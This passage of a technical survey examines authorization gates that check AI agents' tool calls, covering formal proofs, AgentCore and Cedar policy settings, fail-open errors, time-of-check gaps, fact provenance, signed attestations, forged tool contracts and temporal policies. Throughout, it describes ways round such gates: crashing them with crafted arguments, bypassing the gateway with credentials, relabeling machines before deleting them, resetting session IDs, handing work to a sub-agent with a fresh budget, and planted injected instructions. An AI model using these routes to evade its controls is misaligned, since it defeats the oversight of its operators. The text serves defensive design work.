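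Iammongkol and colleagues run the gate on seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of its own. The kernel keeps a faulty component from overwriting the gate's memory and ensures that every request reaches the gate. These guarantees assume that the hardware works as specified. The deployed system also includes drivers and startup code that the kernel's proof does not cover.

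### The command-gate theorem

Bhattarai and Vu state a theorem about the gate in their propose, decide and execute design. If the authorization function is "correctly implemented (deterministic, complete mediation, non-LLM)", then no model output can cause an action that is outside the fixed vocabulary or that the function denies.

The conclusion follows almost immediately from the premises. Complete mediation means an action runs only if the gate has allowed it, and correct implementation means the gate allows an action only if the authorization function does. An action the function denies therefore never runs. The theorem is still useful because its premises require nothing of the model, so the conclusion holds even if the model is confused or under an attacker's control.

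Anyone who cites the theorem for a real system has to establish its premises separately, which is the hard part. Bhattarai and Vu list the components that must be trustworthy, including the parser, the policy engine and the adapters that turn allowed proposals into tool calls. If an adapter turns an approved request to stop a machine into a call that deletes it, the system takes an unauthorized action even though the policy engine worked correctly.

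### AgentCore's gateway

AWS made AgentCore's policy feature generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The gate is part of a gateway between the agent and its tools, outside the agent's code. In an example from AWS's *Policy Overview*, the gateway receives a tool call for a $450 refund, along with a login token that identifies the user. It takes the principal from the token and maps the tool call to an action and a context, as Strands Agents does. A Cedar policy permits this user to make refunds under $500, so the gateway allows the call.

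The gateway denies by default, and AWS's *Policy authoring guide* states that an engine with no policies denies everything. When an agent asks which tools are available, the gateway leaves out those that the policies would always deny.

AWS describes the gateway as a checkpoint that the model can't circumvent, but also states that enforcement applies to tool traffic routed through it. An agent with a database password and a network connection can bypass the gateway. *SecureClaw* (2026), a design for controlling agents, prevents this by allowing only one trusted component to reach the external service. A company that uses AgentCore has to set up equivalent protection itself by keeping credentials away from the agent and restricting its network access.

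Even a call that passes through the gateway may meet no enforcement. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes two settings, one for the policy engine attached to a gateway and one for each policy:

| Engine setting | Policy set to `ACTIVE` | Policy set to `LOG_ONLY` |
|---|---|---|
| `ENFORCE` | enforced | logged only |
| `LOG_ONLY` | logged only | logged only |

When the engine is in log-only mode, the gateway records the calls it would have denied but blocks nothing. This is a sensible way to try out a policy, because the log shows how many real calls a new rule would have stopped. However, log-only mode is easy to leave on by mistake. In AWS's example policy list, a log-only policy has the status `ACTIVE`, which is separate from its enforcement mode. The engine's own mode is part of the gateway's configuration and does not appear in that list.

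A log-only rule can also invalidate a proof. Suppose the forbid rule on production machines is in log-only mode. A solver that analyzes both termination rules will prove that nobody can terminate a production machine without approval, but the gate enforces only the permit rule, which lets any operator do so. The solver has to analyze only the rules that the gate enforces.

When someone attaches policies to a gateway, AWS runs its own analysis on the whole set and rejects the change if it finds an error. This helps ensure that the deployed version is the one that was checked. However, AWS's example command for creating a log-only policy includes the setting `IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS`, so a team should find out which checks its deployment scripts switch off. Changes also take a few seconds to apply, during which the gateway may still use the old policy. The gate built by Iammongkol and colleagues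 instead makes new requests wait until an update is complete.

### When the gate raises an error

Reddy and colleagues let a tool call proceed if a gate crashes, because they did not want bugs in their gates to block legitimate calls. That is reasonable in an experiment that measures how many tasks an agent completes. In a security system, it changes the policy to

`allow = G(x) OR gate_crashes`

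The model chooses the tool's arguments, so an attacker who influences the model may be able to crash the gate. For example, a gate might compare a payment's amount with 1,000 and raise an error if the amount arrives as the text "5,000". If the payment tool accepts text, the payment goes through.

*Before the Tool Call* (2026) makes the opposite choice part of its definition of authorization, which requires a denial if the policy is unavailable or the agent's credentials are invalid or out of date. *Bounded Agents* (2026) also denies an action if the gateway cannot reach the store where it records evidence. Failing closed in this way means that an outage in the logging system stops every agent. Stopping is usually better than acting without a check when an agent is deleting machines or moving money, but it may not be when the agent is looking up a flight time.

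Proofs about code can rule out some of these cases. EverParse proves that the C function in Iammongkol and colleagues' gate always finishes and never reads outside its block of memory, but the components around the function can still crash.

### Between the decision and the action

The call that runs must be the same one the gate checked. If the agent's software can change a payment's recipient after the gate approves it, the approval no longer guarantees that the payment follows the policy.

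*SecureClaw* prevents this with a digest, a short code calculated from the whole request that changes if any part of the request does. The gateway first puts the request into a standard form, so that unimportant differences, such as the order of the fields, don't change the digest. It then calculates the digest with a secret key and attaches the decision to the digest. The component that executes the call checks the digest and refuses if the request has changed.

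*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) describes a gateway that stores the call while a person approves it on a phone, then runs the stored copy. Each approval works once. If the agent sends different arguments in the meantime, the gateway refuses them and runs nothing. *ZeroGate* (2026) is similarly strict about writes to cloud storage. It requires a new pass if the action's digest changes, even when the new file is smaller. A smaller file may well be harmless, but to allow it, the executing component would have to determine which changes matter, and that is the gate's job. The signature on a pass identifies who issued it but doesn't show that the decision was sound.

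A digest cannot detect changes in the outside world. Suppose the gate approves terminating an idle standby server. Before the call runs, the main server fails and the standby takes over. The call and its digest are unchanged, but the machine now serves customers. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in agents that use a web browser, where a page can change after the agent chooses a button but before it clicks.

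*Mind the Gap* (2025) studied the problem in agents that check something with one tool and then act on it with another. It proposes rewriting the prompt so that the agent plans fewer such sequences, monitoring for risky pairs of tools, and merging a risky pair into one tool. On a benchmark of 66 tasks, the three measures together reduced the share of runs with such a flaw only from 12% to 8%, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field. The monitor relies on a language model to label the risky pairs, so it can miss some.

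A more dependable remedy is for the tool to check the condition and act in a single operation that nothing can interrupt. Databases offer this for their own records, but a cloud console may not. If it doesn't, the gate can at least look up the facts again just before the call runs. Rechecking matters most when a person must approve the call, because approval may take hours.

Simultaneous calls can also exceed a limit that each call would satisfy on its own. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an AWS example in which a policy limits an agent's transfers to a total of $5,000. The agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same time. If the policy adds up completed transfers, the total is zero at each decision, so the gate allows all three and $6,000 leaves the account. If it adds up requested transfers, the third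 request brings the total to $6,000 and the gate denies it. In Dogwood, the two versions of the policy differ by one word. Counting requests is safer, but a failed transfer uses up part of the limit unless the policy subtracts it.

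## Whether the flags are true

A gate can apply the right policy to the right call and still let an agent terminate a production machine if the inventory wrongly lists it as a test machine. Oracle says the effectiveness of its design depends on the accuracy of the facts the decision engine receives. A solver cannot check whether the flags are accurate because it has no access to the machines they describe.

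### The gap between the proof and the world

The solver proves that, for every setting x of the flags,

`G(x) implies S(x)`

For the termination rule, S(x) is `NOT (production AND NOT approved)`. What the company wants is a statement about its machines, namely that every action the gate allows is safe. Let w be the actual situation, f(w) the flags that the fact source sets in that situation, and t(w) the values those flags would have if they were all correct. The argument from the proof to the machines has four steps:

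1. The gate allows the action, so G(f(w)) is true.
2. By the solver's proof, S(f(w)) is true.
3. If the fact source is right, f(w) equals t(w), so S(t(w)) is true.
4. If S captures safety, the action is safe in w.

The solver establishes only step 2. Step 3 depends on databases, people and sensors. Step 4 fails if somebody has mistranslated the rule, or if no flag covers the harm, for example, when a test machine holds the only copy of someone's results.

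*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) proves that its gate, which runs policies written in Lean, allows a call only if the call's context satisfies the policy. The context consists of the proposed call, the history of earlier events, and evidence that a trusted program takes from the environment. To conclude anything about the environment itself, the paper has to assume that this evidence reflects it faithfully and that every consequential call passes through the gate. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which checks agents' tools against logical rules, similarly warns that an incomplete fact about a tool can still produce a wrong decision.

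### What a 2% error rate does

In an invented example, agents working for authorized operators send the gate 10,000 termination requests, each for a different machine and none with an approved change request. Of these machines, 3,000 serve production and 7,000 are test machines. The inventory mislabels 2% of each kind. The gate evaluates the termination policy without error.

| Actual machine | Label in the inventory | Requests | Decision | Result |
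|---|---|---|---|---|
| production | production | 2,940 | deny | correct |
| production | test | **60** | **allow** | production machine terminated |
| test | test | 6,860 | allow | correct |
| test | production | 140 | deny | wrongly refused |

The company loses 60 production machines, although all 10,000 decisions follow the policy. An auditor who reran the gate on the logged flags would get the same results and find nothing wrong. Without the gate, the company would have lost all 3,000 production machines, so the gate prevented 98% of the losses. The remaining 2% comes from errors in the inventory, so a better solver or evaluator would not reduce it.

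This calculation assumes that mislabeled machines are no more likely than others to be proposed for termination. That is optimistic for a clean-up job, because the agents look for machines with little load and no obvious owner, whose labels are less likely to have been kept up to date. If 10% of the production machines that the agents propose were mislabeled, the company would lose 300 of them.

Refusals can make the selection worse. Suppose an agent has to free a certain amount of capacity and tries another machine whenever the gate refuses. The gate will block every attempt to remove a correctly labeled production machine but allow the agent to remove a mislabeled one on the first try. Given enough attempts, the agent will find every mislabeled machine in the company without meaning to evade the gate.

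A random check of the inventory can therefore underestimate the danger. Checking the requests that the gate allowed is more informative. In the example, 60 of the 6,920 allowed requests involved production machines and should have been blocked, so a sample of 500 would include about four of them.

More flags mean more chances of an error. If each of ten flags is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.99 to the power 10, or about 0.90, so roughly one decision in ten would use at least one wrong flag. Many of those errors wouldn't change the result. Real errors also tend to cluster. If one stale database sets several flags, they can all be wrong together, and checking one against another may not reveal the mistake.

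### Which errors cause harm

The 140 wrongly refused requests cost somebody time, while the 60 wrongly allowed ones may have stopped a service. As with missing facts, the dangerous direction depends on whether the policy negates the flag:

| Flag | Wrongly true | Wrongly false |
|---|---|---|
| `operator` | can let an unauthorized person terminate a machine | can refuse an operator |
| `production` | can refuse a test machine | can allow an unapproved termination in production |
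| `approved` | can allow an unapproved termination in production | can refuse an approved termination |

A flag that appears both with and without a NOT can be dangerous in either direction. Take a policy that lets approved production machines go, and also idle machines outside production:

`(production AND approved) OR (NOT production AND idle)`

If `production` is false for a production machine, the machine can be removed without approval when it is idle. If `production` is true for a test machine, the machine can be removed while busy because somebody has approved the request, even though the policy requires test machines to be idle.

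Step 3 of the argument therefore asks for more than it needs. The flags don't all have to be right, as long as the gate never allows an action on the flags it receives that it would deny on the true ones. The design rule that follows is to require positive evidence of safety, as a precondition does. The termination policy becomes

`allow = operator AND (confirmed_test OR approved)`

Every flag now counts in favor of the action, and the fact source sets a flag to true only if it has evidence. Renaming a flag to `confirmed_test` leaves the policy with the same weakness if the software still sets the flag to true whenever it finds no production tag. Before setting it to true, the software has to find a record in which somebody classified the machine as a test machine.

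Suppose that 50 of the 60 mislabeled production machines had no tag, so the inventory counted them as test machines by default, and that somebody had tagged the other ten as test machines by mistake. The new policy stops the agents from terminating the 50 untagged machines, but not the other ten. It also affects real test machines. If 1,000 of the 7,000 have no tag, the agents cannot terminate them until somebody tags them or approves the request. That delay is probably acceptable for a clean-up job.

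Sankar and colleagues build part of this rule into their evaluator. It distinguishes a false condition from one it could not evaluate, and an error in any relevant condition blocks the call. A missing `production` record therefore cannot make `NOT production` true and so allow the call. But a record that is present and wrong raises no error, so the ten machines with mistaken tags would still be lost.

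### Keeping out the agent's own claims

The likely errors depend on where a fact came from and who vouches for it. The agent is the worst source. If the gate sets `approved` to true because the agent writes that a manager has approved the termination, the gate will let the agent act even when the agent is wrong about the approval.

Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Hallucination as Exploit*, tested this arrangement by replaying actions that GPT-5.4 had planned for 7,488 tasks. When the model that proposed an action could also certify the facts behind it, every unsafe action went ahead, just as with no gate.

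This can happen even if the agent invents nothing, because it may have read an email in which an attacker claims that the approval exists. *PROVISO* (2026) therefore treats everything an agent produces after reading outside material, including its reasoning, as having the same provenance as that material, so an agent's summary of an email is no better as evidence than the email.

Several systems exclude the agent's claims from their fact store, the record of facts that the gate may use. The store in NOMOS contains only fields from tool results and the user's own messages, so it does not change if the agent asserts that the user has approved a transfer. The gate in *LedgerAgent* (2026) uses only a ledger of what the agent has observed. If the evidence a rule needs is missing or inconsistent, the gate sends the call back for revision, and the agent may repeat a lookup to get current data.

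*Sapien* (2026) also compares a call's arguments with earlier results. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", its example policy blocks the payment if the agent has not read the invoice list, if the payment goes to another vendor, or if the agent made up the amount. The policy would not detect a forged invoice in the list, because the agent did observe the forged amount.

Anthropic applies the same principle to a checker that is itself a language model rather than a Boolean gate. It evaluates an agent's actions before they run, and it sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages and the tools' outputs so that neither can persuade the checker that an action is justified. But this also means the checker can't use a tool's output to confirm a fact.

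### When a model fills in the flags

A different model can introduce the same kind of error after the policy has been formally verified. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write a policy as a Python function and uses a program verifier to prove that the function meets a contract. If the contract's preconditions are true when the function starts, the postconditions are true when it finishes.

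At run time, the function needs arguments, such as a user's role, but the agent's data may be unstructured text. In the experiments, a language model reads the data and fills in the arguments, because ordinary code would have been less flexible. The proof covers the function but not whether the model fills in the arguments correctly.

One benchmark concerns hospital databases to which different staff have different access. Suppose a nurse writes a message that sounds as if it came from a physician, and the model fills in `role = "physician"`. The verified function then opens records she isn't allowed to see. Ordinary code could have read the role from her login, which would have been a better source.

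For some flags, there is no such record. A database won't show whether an email paraphrases a confidential plan, so the gate needs a person or a model to judge. The model's error rate on ordinary email is then a poor guide to its performance against an attacker, who can keep rewording a message until the model misses it. A safer use of such a flag is to let it only add refusals:

`allow = permitted_by_records AND NOT looks_confidential`

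If the model misses a confidential plan, the gate makes the same decision it would have made without the model. The email still leaks, but the model's mistake gives the agent no permission beyond what the records allowed.

### Database fields

Databases are a better source because the gate can read them without going through the agent, as Reddy and colleagues' gates do. Sankar and colleagues take a snapshot of the database before each decision and give it a revision number that covers the data the authorization depends on.

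A database field can still be wrong, like the labels in the inventory, and sometimes the agent can change it. If one of the agent's tools edits machine tags, the agent could relabel a production machine as a test machine and then terminate it, and the gate might allow both calls. Any tool that changes a fact therefore needs rules at least as strict as those for the actions that depend on it.

Outsiders write some fields too. Anyone who sends a payment can usually add a message, which the recipient's bank stores next to the amount. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026), a follow-up to NOMOS, describes a fact store with separate entries for the user's own words, text from tool results, and people named in the sender or recipient field of an account record. Text from a tool result never moves into the user's entry, so an instruction hidden in an invoice cannot count as the user's request.

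Some unwanted calls still satisfy the rules. A payee in the account's history counts as known, so the gate allows a payment to that person even if the instruction came from an attacker. In Yu and colleagues' tests on a simulated bank, this happened in 8 of 288 runs under attack. The known-payee flag was correct each time, but the failure was in step 4, because knowing the payee doesn't show that the user wants to pay them now.

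Strict provenance also blocks some legitimate work. In another task from the simulated bank, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the payee's account number appears only in that file. The gate refuses the payment because an attacker who could edit the file could have changed the number, and the gate has no other record to compare it with.

### What a user's word establishes

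The user is the best source for some facts. *PolicyGuide* (2026) instructs a model that judges agents' actions to accept the user's word on their own consent, choices and preferences. But it requires a tool result to confirm a condition that the policy depends on, and the tool result prevails if the user contradicts it.

A passenger might ask for a refund and say that she bought insurance. Her word is enough to establish that she wants to cancel, but the airline's records should determine whether she has insurance, especially because she would benefit from a false claim.

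Consent also needs limits, because a user agrees to a particular action at a particular time. In NOMOS, a confirmation covers only one attempt at a change, so the agent must ask again if that attempt fails. Yu and colleagues argue that an agent that retries on its own can drift far from what the user approved. Sankar and colleagues tie each confirmation to the exact call and to the revision of the data that the decision depends on. In their retail example, the customer confirms an exchange on a trusted screen, so a note planted in a tool's output cannot pass for a confirmation.

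Even the user's messages can contain someone else's words. If she pastes an email into the chat, a fact store that attributes the whole message to her will treat any instructions in the email as her own.

### Evidence with a trust label

Zhang and colleagues attach to each piece of evidence a record of where it came from. They study agents that work from screenshots, web pages and documents, where a misread invoice can lead to a wrong payment. Separate programs called verifiers inspect the same material as the agent. One reads the web page's code, another recognizes text in images, and another reads the accessibility tree, the description of a page that screen readers use.

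A verifier issues a certificate, a structured record of one finding. It records the finding's type and value, where on the page it came from, which verifier made it and when, the verifier's confidence, and how far the gate may trust the source. For example, a certificate might contain the text "Pay Vendor A" with a confidence of 0.93 and mark it as untrusted visual content. This certificate is good evidence that the text appears on the page, but it does not authorize a payment.

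Each kind of action has a list of facts that need certificates. To send an email, the agent needs a trusted recipient, text that the user intended, and a permitted attachment. If p1 to pn are the facts on the list, then

`allow = accepted(p1) AND … AND accepted(pn)`

The gate accepts a fact that has a matching certificate with enough confidence and a high enough trust label. The agent's own text never counts as a certificate. If the evidence is incomplete but the action is reversible, the gate requires confirmation. It blocks the action if the evidence contradicts the claimed fact or lacks the required provenance.

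Zhang and colleagues prove that lowering a certificate's trust label can turn an allow into a block but never the reverse. A lower label can only remove accepted facts, and because the formula contains no NOT, removing one can only make the result stricter. The original termination policy lacks this property because it contains `NOT production`, which would become true if the gate ignored an untrusted record that the machine serves production.

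The invariant does not help if a label is too high to begin with. To reduce that risk, the gate accepts a claim about provenance only if at least one verifier marks the source as trusted and none marks it as untrusted. Every verifier needs to run, because a missing one might be the only one that would have marked the source as untrusted. In one test, 40% of the attacks that relied on false beliefs got past the gate when it used a single verifier, and none did when it used all of them.

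### Adding up the errors

Zhang and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the probability that unsupported text from the model leads the gate to allow an action it should have stopped:

`P(wrongly allowed) ≤ omission + bypass + e1 + … + ek`

Here `omission` is the probability that the action's list leaves out a fact that matters, and `bypass` is the probability that a software fault lets the call bypass the gate. Each e is the probability that the gate accepts a particular fact without real support, and the sum covers the k facts that lack real support.

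The limit holds even if the errors are related, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their individual chances. For ten unsupported flags with a 1% error rate each, the e terms add up to 10%, slightly more than the 9.6% chance of at least one error if the errors are independent. Proving that G(x) implies S(x) does not reduce any of these e terms.

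Omissions can be a larger problem than wrong flags. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to write the lists of required facts for 12 new tools. Experts had defined 50 conditions for these tools, and the model found 46% of them under strict matching and 88% under a looser standard. The lists were complete only after a round of repairs and an expert's approval.

Requiring a second source can greatly reduce an e term if the sources are independent. Suppose the company has two inventories, each wrong about 2% of machines, and the gate treats a machine as a test machine only if both agree. The probability that both are wrong about a given production machine is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. The company would expect to lose about one of its 3,000 production machines instead of 60. But the gate would wrongly refuse about 277 test machines instead of 140, because an error in either inventory would cause a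 refusal.

If both inventories copy their labels from the same deployment script, they make the same mistakes and the company still loses 60. Zhang and colleagues' tests include both situations. After they strengthened their verifiers, four of five types of attack on the accessibility tree still fooled the verifier that read it, but the full gate blocked all of them. When they attacked several unstrengthened verifiers at once, the combined check failed in all 100 attempts.

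### Signed statements from independent sources

The gate may also need a fact from another department or company, often delivered through the agent. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes a method modeled on how institutions supervise professionals. A physician who prescribes a controlled drug needs a verified patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid license, each from a separate authority. In the proposed system, each authority supplies an attestation, a digitally signed statement that a fact is true.

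In one example, an agent wants to put new software into production:

1. The agent declares the action. The gate returns a random identifier for this request and a list of the attestations it needs.
2. The agent contacts the systems responsible for testing, code review and security scanning. Each checks its own condition and signs the result together with the identifier and an expiry time.
3. The gate checks the signatures, confirms that every attestation has the right identifier and has not expired, and makes sure that none is missing.
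4. The gate evaluates a Cedar policy on the signed facts. The policy requires, among other things, passed tests, at least two approvals and no serious vulnerabilities.

The agent delivers the evidence but cannot alter it, because it has none of the signing keys. The identifier stops the agent from reusing an attestation from an earlier request. The expiry time limits how long a fact can go unchecked before the action runs, though the fact may still change within that time.

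Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that the gate verifies only that an authority signed a statement, not that the statement is true. If an attacker steals a signing key or takes over one of the systems that supply these statements, the gate will accept false statements. Salfeld-Nebgen also notes that the method doesn't establish that the declared action is what the user wanted, and that an agent could divide a harmful goal into steps that each have valid attestations.

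The direction of errors matters for signed facts too. Salfeld-Nebgen's second example, a policy for prescriptions, contains this condition:

`if is_controlled_substance then dea_schedule_authorized else true`

The DEA is the US agency that regulates controlled drugs, and `dea_schedule_authorized` records whether the prescriber may prescribe this class of drug. If the drug database wrongly signs `is_controlled_substance = false`, the policy skips the check on the prescriber's authorization. The policy could require positive evidence instead, using `confirmed_uncontrolled OR dea_schedule_authorized`, but a mistaken confirmation could still bypass the check.

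### False descriptions of tools

Some gates also depend on facts about the tools an agent uses. In *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts*, Iyer and Babu (2026) examine a gate that hides dangerous tools from an agent unless they are necessary for its goal and authorized. The gate relies on a contract for each tool, a structured description of what the tool needs, what it produces, its risk and the authorization it requires. Companies often get tools from outside suppliers, who may also write the contracts.

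Forged contracts made this gate expose dangerous tools it would otherwise have hidden. The gate's logic worked as designed, and the attacker didn't have to persuade the agent to break a rule. False information about what a tool needs and produces did the most damage. Changing only the risk label was much less effective, because the gate first checks whether a tool helps reach the goal.

Iyer and Babu propose a verifier called ContractGuard, which corrects the contracts before the gate reads them. It has three defenses:

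- **Signed provenance** checks who signed a contract. If the signer is not trusted, ContractGuard substitutes a trusted reference copy of the contract, or removes the tool if there is no such copy. This stops forgeries from unknown sources but does not examine the contents of a contract with a trusted signature.
- **Typed contract attestation** compares the contents with the reference copy. It covers the tool's requirements, effects, risk and authorization, and restores any field that differs. A tool therefore cannot claim the power to grant an authorization that the reference copy does not give it.
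- **Runtime effect verification** compares what a tool actually returns with the effects in its contract. ContractGuard discards any undeclared effect before it reaches the state that the gate uses for later decisions. This covers a tool with an accurate-looking contract that behaves differently when it runs.

Iyer and Babu tested the defenses in a simulation with 100 tools, eight of them high-risk targets. They searched 256 combinations of changes for each target. They found a successful combination for seven targets with only the first defense or the first two, and for none with all three. The gate also kept every legitimate tool and completed the same tasks as before.

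During development, the search also found a way around an early version of the second defense, which checked only the authorizations a tool could grant. Comparing all four fields closed that gap. The final result is exhaustive for the changes that Iyer and Babu modeled, but it does not cover the kinds of changes they left out.

Runtime verification also comes too late for some actions. If a tool sends an email when its contract does not declare that it sends email, ContractGuard can keep that undeclared effect from influencing the gate's next decision, but it cannot recall the email. For irreversible actions, Iyer and Babu recommend a further check before the tool runs, such as a trial run or a person's confirmation.

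### Whether attestation closes the gap

ContractGuard's guarantees depend on the reference copies. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that if an attacker can replace those copies or forge a trusted signature, ContractGuard offers no defense. It would even replace accurate contracts with the attacker's versions. They compare this with secure web connections, which depend on the organizations that issue websites' certificates.

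Attestation moves trust to the attester. This is often an improvement, because a company can protect one signed registry more easily than every message and tool description that might influence a gate. A signature also identifies the source of a wrong fact, so the company can measure how often that source is wrong. But whoever controls the inventory's signing key can get any machine past the termination gate, regardless of what has been proved about the policy.

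An honest attester can also be wrong. If the inventory in the 10,000-request example signed all its labels, the wrong labels on the 60 production machines would have valid signatures, and the gate would still allow those machines to be terminated. To prevent this, somebody has to check the labels against the machines.

A program could do part of this by checking whether a machine has handled customer traffic in the past month and signing the result. That would probably catch many mislabeled servers, but it would miss an idle standby server. The engineer who set it up may be the only person who knows what it is for, and the gate can use that knowledge only if she has recorded it.

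## Requirements that flags cannot express

Even if the engineer has recorded what the standby server is for and every other flag is correct, the gate can still allow an action that the company would want to stop, because any two actions with the same flags get the same decision. Pérez-Acle (2026) proves the general form of this limit in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*. A Boolean formula over a finite list of tests can separate permitted actions from forbidden ones only if every permitted action differs from every forbidden one on at least one test. When a harmless action and a harmful one have the same flags, somebody has to add a test that tells them apart. Sometimes that is easy, but in other cases the test needs a person's judgment, or no program can carry it out reliably.

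### Running totals

A refund agent has a limit of $100 per refund. If it issues twenty refunds of $95 to one customer, every call passes and the company pays out $1,900. No flag about a single refund would prevent this, because the twentieth refund is identical to the first, so the gate needs a record of earlier refunds.

Let `total` be the amount refunded so far today and `amount` the refund that the agent now proposes. With a daily cap of $1,000, the gate becomes

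`allow = (amount ≤ 100) AND (total + amount ≤ 1000)`

After each allowed refund, the gate adds the amount to the total. Ten refunds of $95 bring the total to $950. An eleventh would bring it to $1,045, so the gate blocks that refund.

Proving that the total never exceeds 1,000 takes more than one query, because the total depends on the gate's own earlier decisions. If the solver may choose any starting total, it can choose 5,000, which breaks the cap before the agent has done anything. If the total has to start at zero, the proof covers only the first refund. Induction solves this with two smaller proofs:

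1. The cap holds at the start, because the total is 0.
2. If the cap holds before a call, it holds afterwards. A refused call leaves the total unchanged, and an allowed call raises it to `total + amount`, which the gate has just compared with 1,000.

For an allowed call, the query in the second proof is

`total ≤ 1000 AND amount ≤ 100 AND total + amount ≤ 1000 AND total + amount > 1000`

The last two conditions contradict each other, so no solution exists and the cap holds after any number of refunds. Moon and Varshney use the same two steps to prove that the abstract model of their agent software is safe.

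A likely programming mistake is to check `total < 1000` without adding the new refund. The solver then finds a case with a total of 950 and a refund amount of 95, which brings the total to 1,045.

An invariant can also be true and still fail the second step. Suppose the agent hands out vouchers of exactly $95 while the total is below 950. The total stops at 950, so it never passes 1,000. But a solver that assumes only that the total is at most 1,000 can pick 940, even though 940 is not a multiple of 95 and can never arise, and 940 + 95 is 1,035. The proof succeeds once somebody strengthens the invariant to "the total is a multiple of 95 and at most 950". Finding such additions can take a lot of work, and a gate that uses only flags never needs them.

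### What a gate can enforce over time

In 2000, the computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program run and stepping in before a violation. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, summarizes Schneider's finding that such monitors enforce only safety properties. The term means rules whose violations always happen by some definite moment and cannot be undone afterward. Examples are the refund cap and Ray's rule that an agent sends nothing further after the user revokes its access.

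"Every complaint eventually gets an answer" is not a safety property, because an answer that hasn't arrived could still come later. A 24-hour deadline would make violations detectable, but a gate still couldn't enforce it, since refusing calls does not produce an answer. The gate could refuse to let the agent open new cases while an old one is overdue, which would put pressure on the agent to answer the old case but wouldn't guarantee that it does.

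Ray extends Schneider's result to gates that refuse single tool calls and let the agent carry on. If the flags are correct, a gate can enforce exactly those safety properties whose permitted histories it can recognize with the memory it has. It cannot enforce Ray's example rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. Software that may delay actions can enforce this rule by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives and then releasing both. A gate must decide as soon as the agent proposes the payment. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it refuses, it may block an agent that was about to comply. The company could avoid the problem with a single tool that pays and confirms together.

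Memory also affects what a solver can prove. Flag policies are always decidable, and Ray shows that policies with counters remain so if the counters only go up and each rule compares one counter with a fixed number. Once a total has passed its cap, the analysis can treat all higher totals as one case. For a cap per recipient, it needs to track only one recipient, because exceeding the cap for any one recipient is a violation. But if counters can go down as well as up and rules can test them for zero, two counters are enough to simulate any computer program, so no algorithm can decide for every such policy whether its rules will ever block anything.

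### Temporal policies in AgentCore

AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (August 2026) describes a way to write rules about sequences of calls. Cedar evaluates each request on its own. Dogwood, which accepts existing Cedar policies, adds temporal conditions that can refer to earlier calls in the same session, including their arguments and results. The gateway stores this history.

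AWS's example is an agent that trades for a private bank's clients. The bank wants the agent to load a portfolio before rebalancing it, look up a price shortly before each trade, and keep its total trades under $60,000 per session. A trade above $25,000 needs an advisor's approval, and each approval covers one trade. After 15 minutes without contact with the advisor, the agent should no longer be able to trade.

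The language can express the approval rule, which allows a large trade if no trade has gone through since the last approval. A second large trade therefore needs a new approval. But the rule as printed does not compare the approved trade with the proposed one. After an advisor approves a $30,000 trade, the agent could use that approval for a $300,000 trade in a different stock.

Other printed rules differ from their descriptions. The cap sums a cost field from price lookups instead of trades. The inactivity rule permits trades unless the advisor has been in touch in the last 15 minutes, the reverse of what the bank wants.

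The way the rules combine is a bigger problem. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, as in Cedar, an action is allowed if at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule does. Five of the seven examples are permit rules for the same trading action. If the bank deployed them together as printed, the freshness rule would allow a trade with a fresh price quote, however much the agent had already traded. To fix this, the bank would have to write each limit as a forbid rule or join all the conditions with AND in a single permit rule. These are teaching examples and easy to repair, but they show how easy it is to get temporal rules wrong. An attempt to prove the $60,000 cap would have exposed the error.

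The definition of a session matters as much as the rules. The application supplies a session ID with each request, and AgentCore combines it with the user's identity. A new ID starts an empty history. An agent could therefore trade up to $600,000 across ten sessions under a $60,000 cap, and if it can influence the ID, it can reset its own total. An empty history is safe for a rule that requires an earlier step, because the gate refuses when that step is missing, but it is unsafe for a cap or a rule against repeating an action, because earlier actions no longer count.

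AWS recommends keeping sessions narrow, because the gateway handles only one authorization request per session at a time. Narrow sessions weaken cumulative limits. The history also goes back at most 24 hours, so these policies cannot express a weekly cap. Any change to the policies invalidates existing sessions. A company that needs a firm limit across all sessions should keep the total in the payment system's records.

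Delegation creates a similar loophole if an agent can pass work to another agent that has a fresh budget. In *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) require a sub-agent's restrictions to be at least as strict as its caller's, and they reduce the budget at each handover.

### Sapien's policy for each task

AWS's rules apply to every task an agent does. *Sapien*, from researchers at Google, has a language model write a new policy for each task, using only the user's request and the tools' documentation. The policy is a pattern of permitted tool calls. For example, `read_inbox . send_email` allows the agent to send an email only after it has read the inbox.

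Sapien turns the pattern into a state machine and tracks which states the agent could be in. Suppose the user asks the agent to forward an invoice from Acme and answer a question from Bob. Both jobs begin with an inbox search, so after two searches it may be unclear which search belongs to which job, and Sapien keeps both possibilities. When the agent forwards a message, Sapien checks whether the message is Acme's invoice under each possibility and drops the one that fails.

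Some tasks cannot have a full policy at the start. If the user writes "do the tasks on my to-do list", the first policy allows the agent only to fetch the list, and Sapien writes the rest after reading it. Anyone who can edit the list can therefore influence the policy.

The researchers tested the policies by assuming that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checking whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. They ran no live attacks. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of long office and programming tasks, Sapien ruled out 64.6% of 212 attacks, compared with 32.4% for a simple list of allowed tools. The gap was smaller on the shorter tasks of AgentDojo, where Sapien ruled out 93–95% and the list 83–87%. Agents completed almost as many tasks as without a policy, but an average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds instead of 548.

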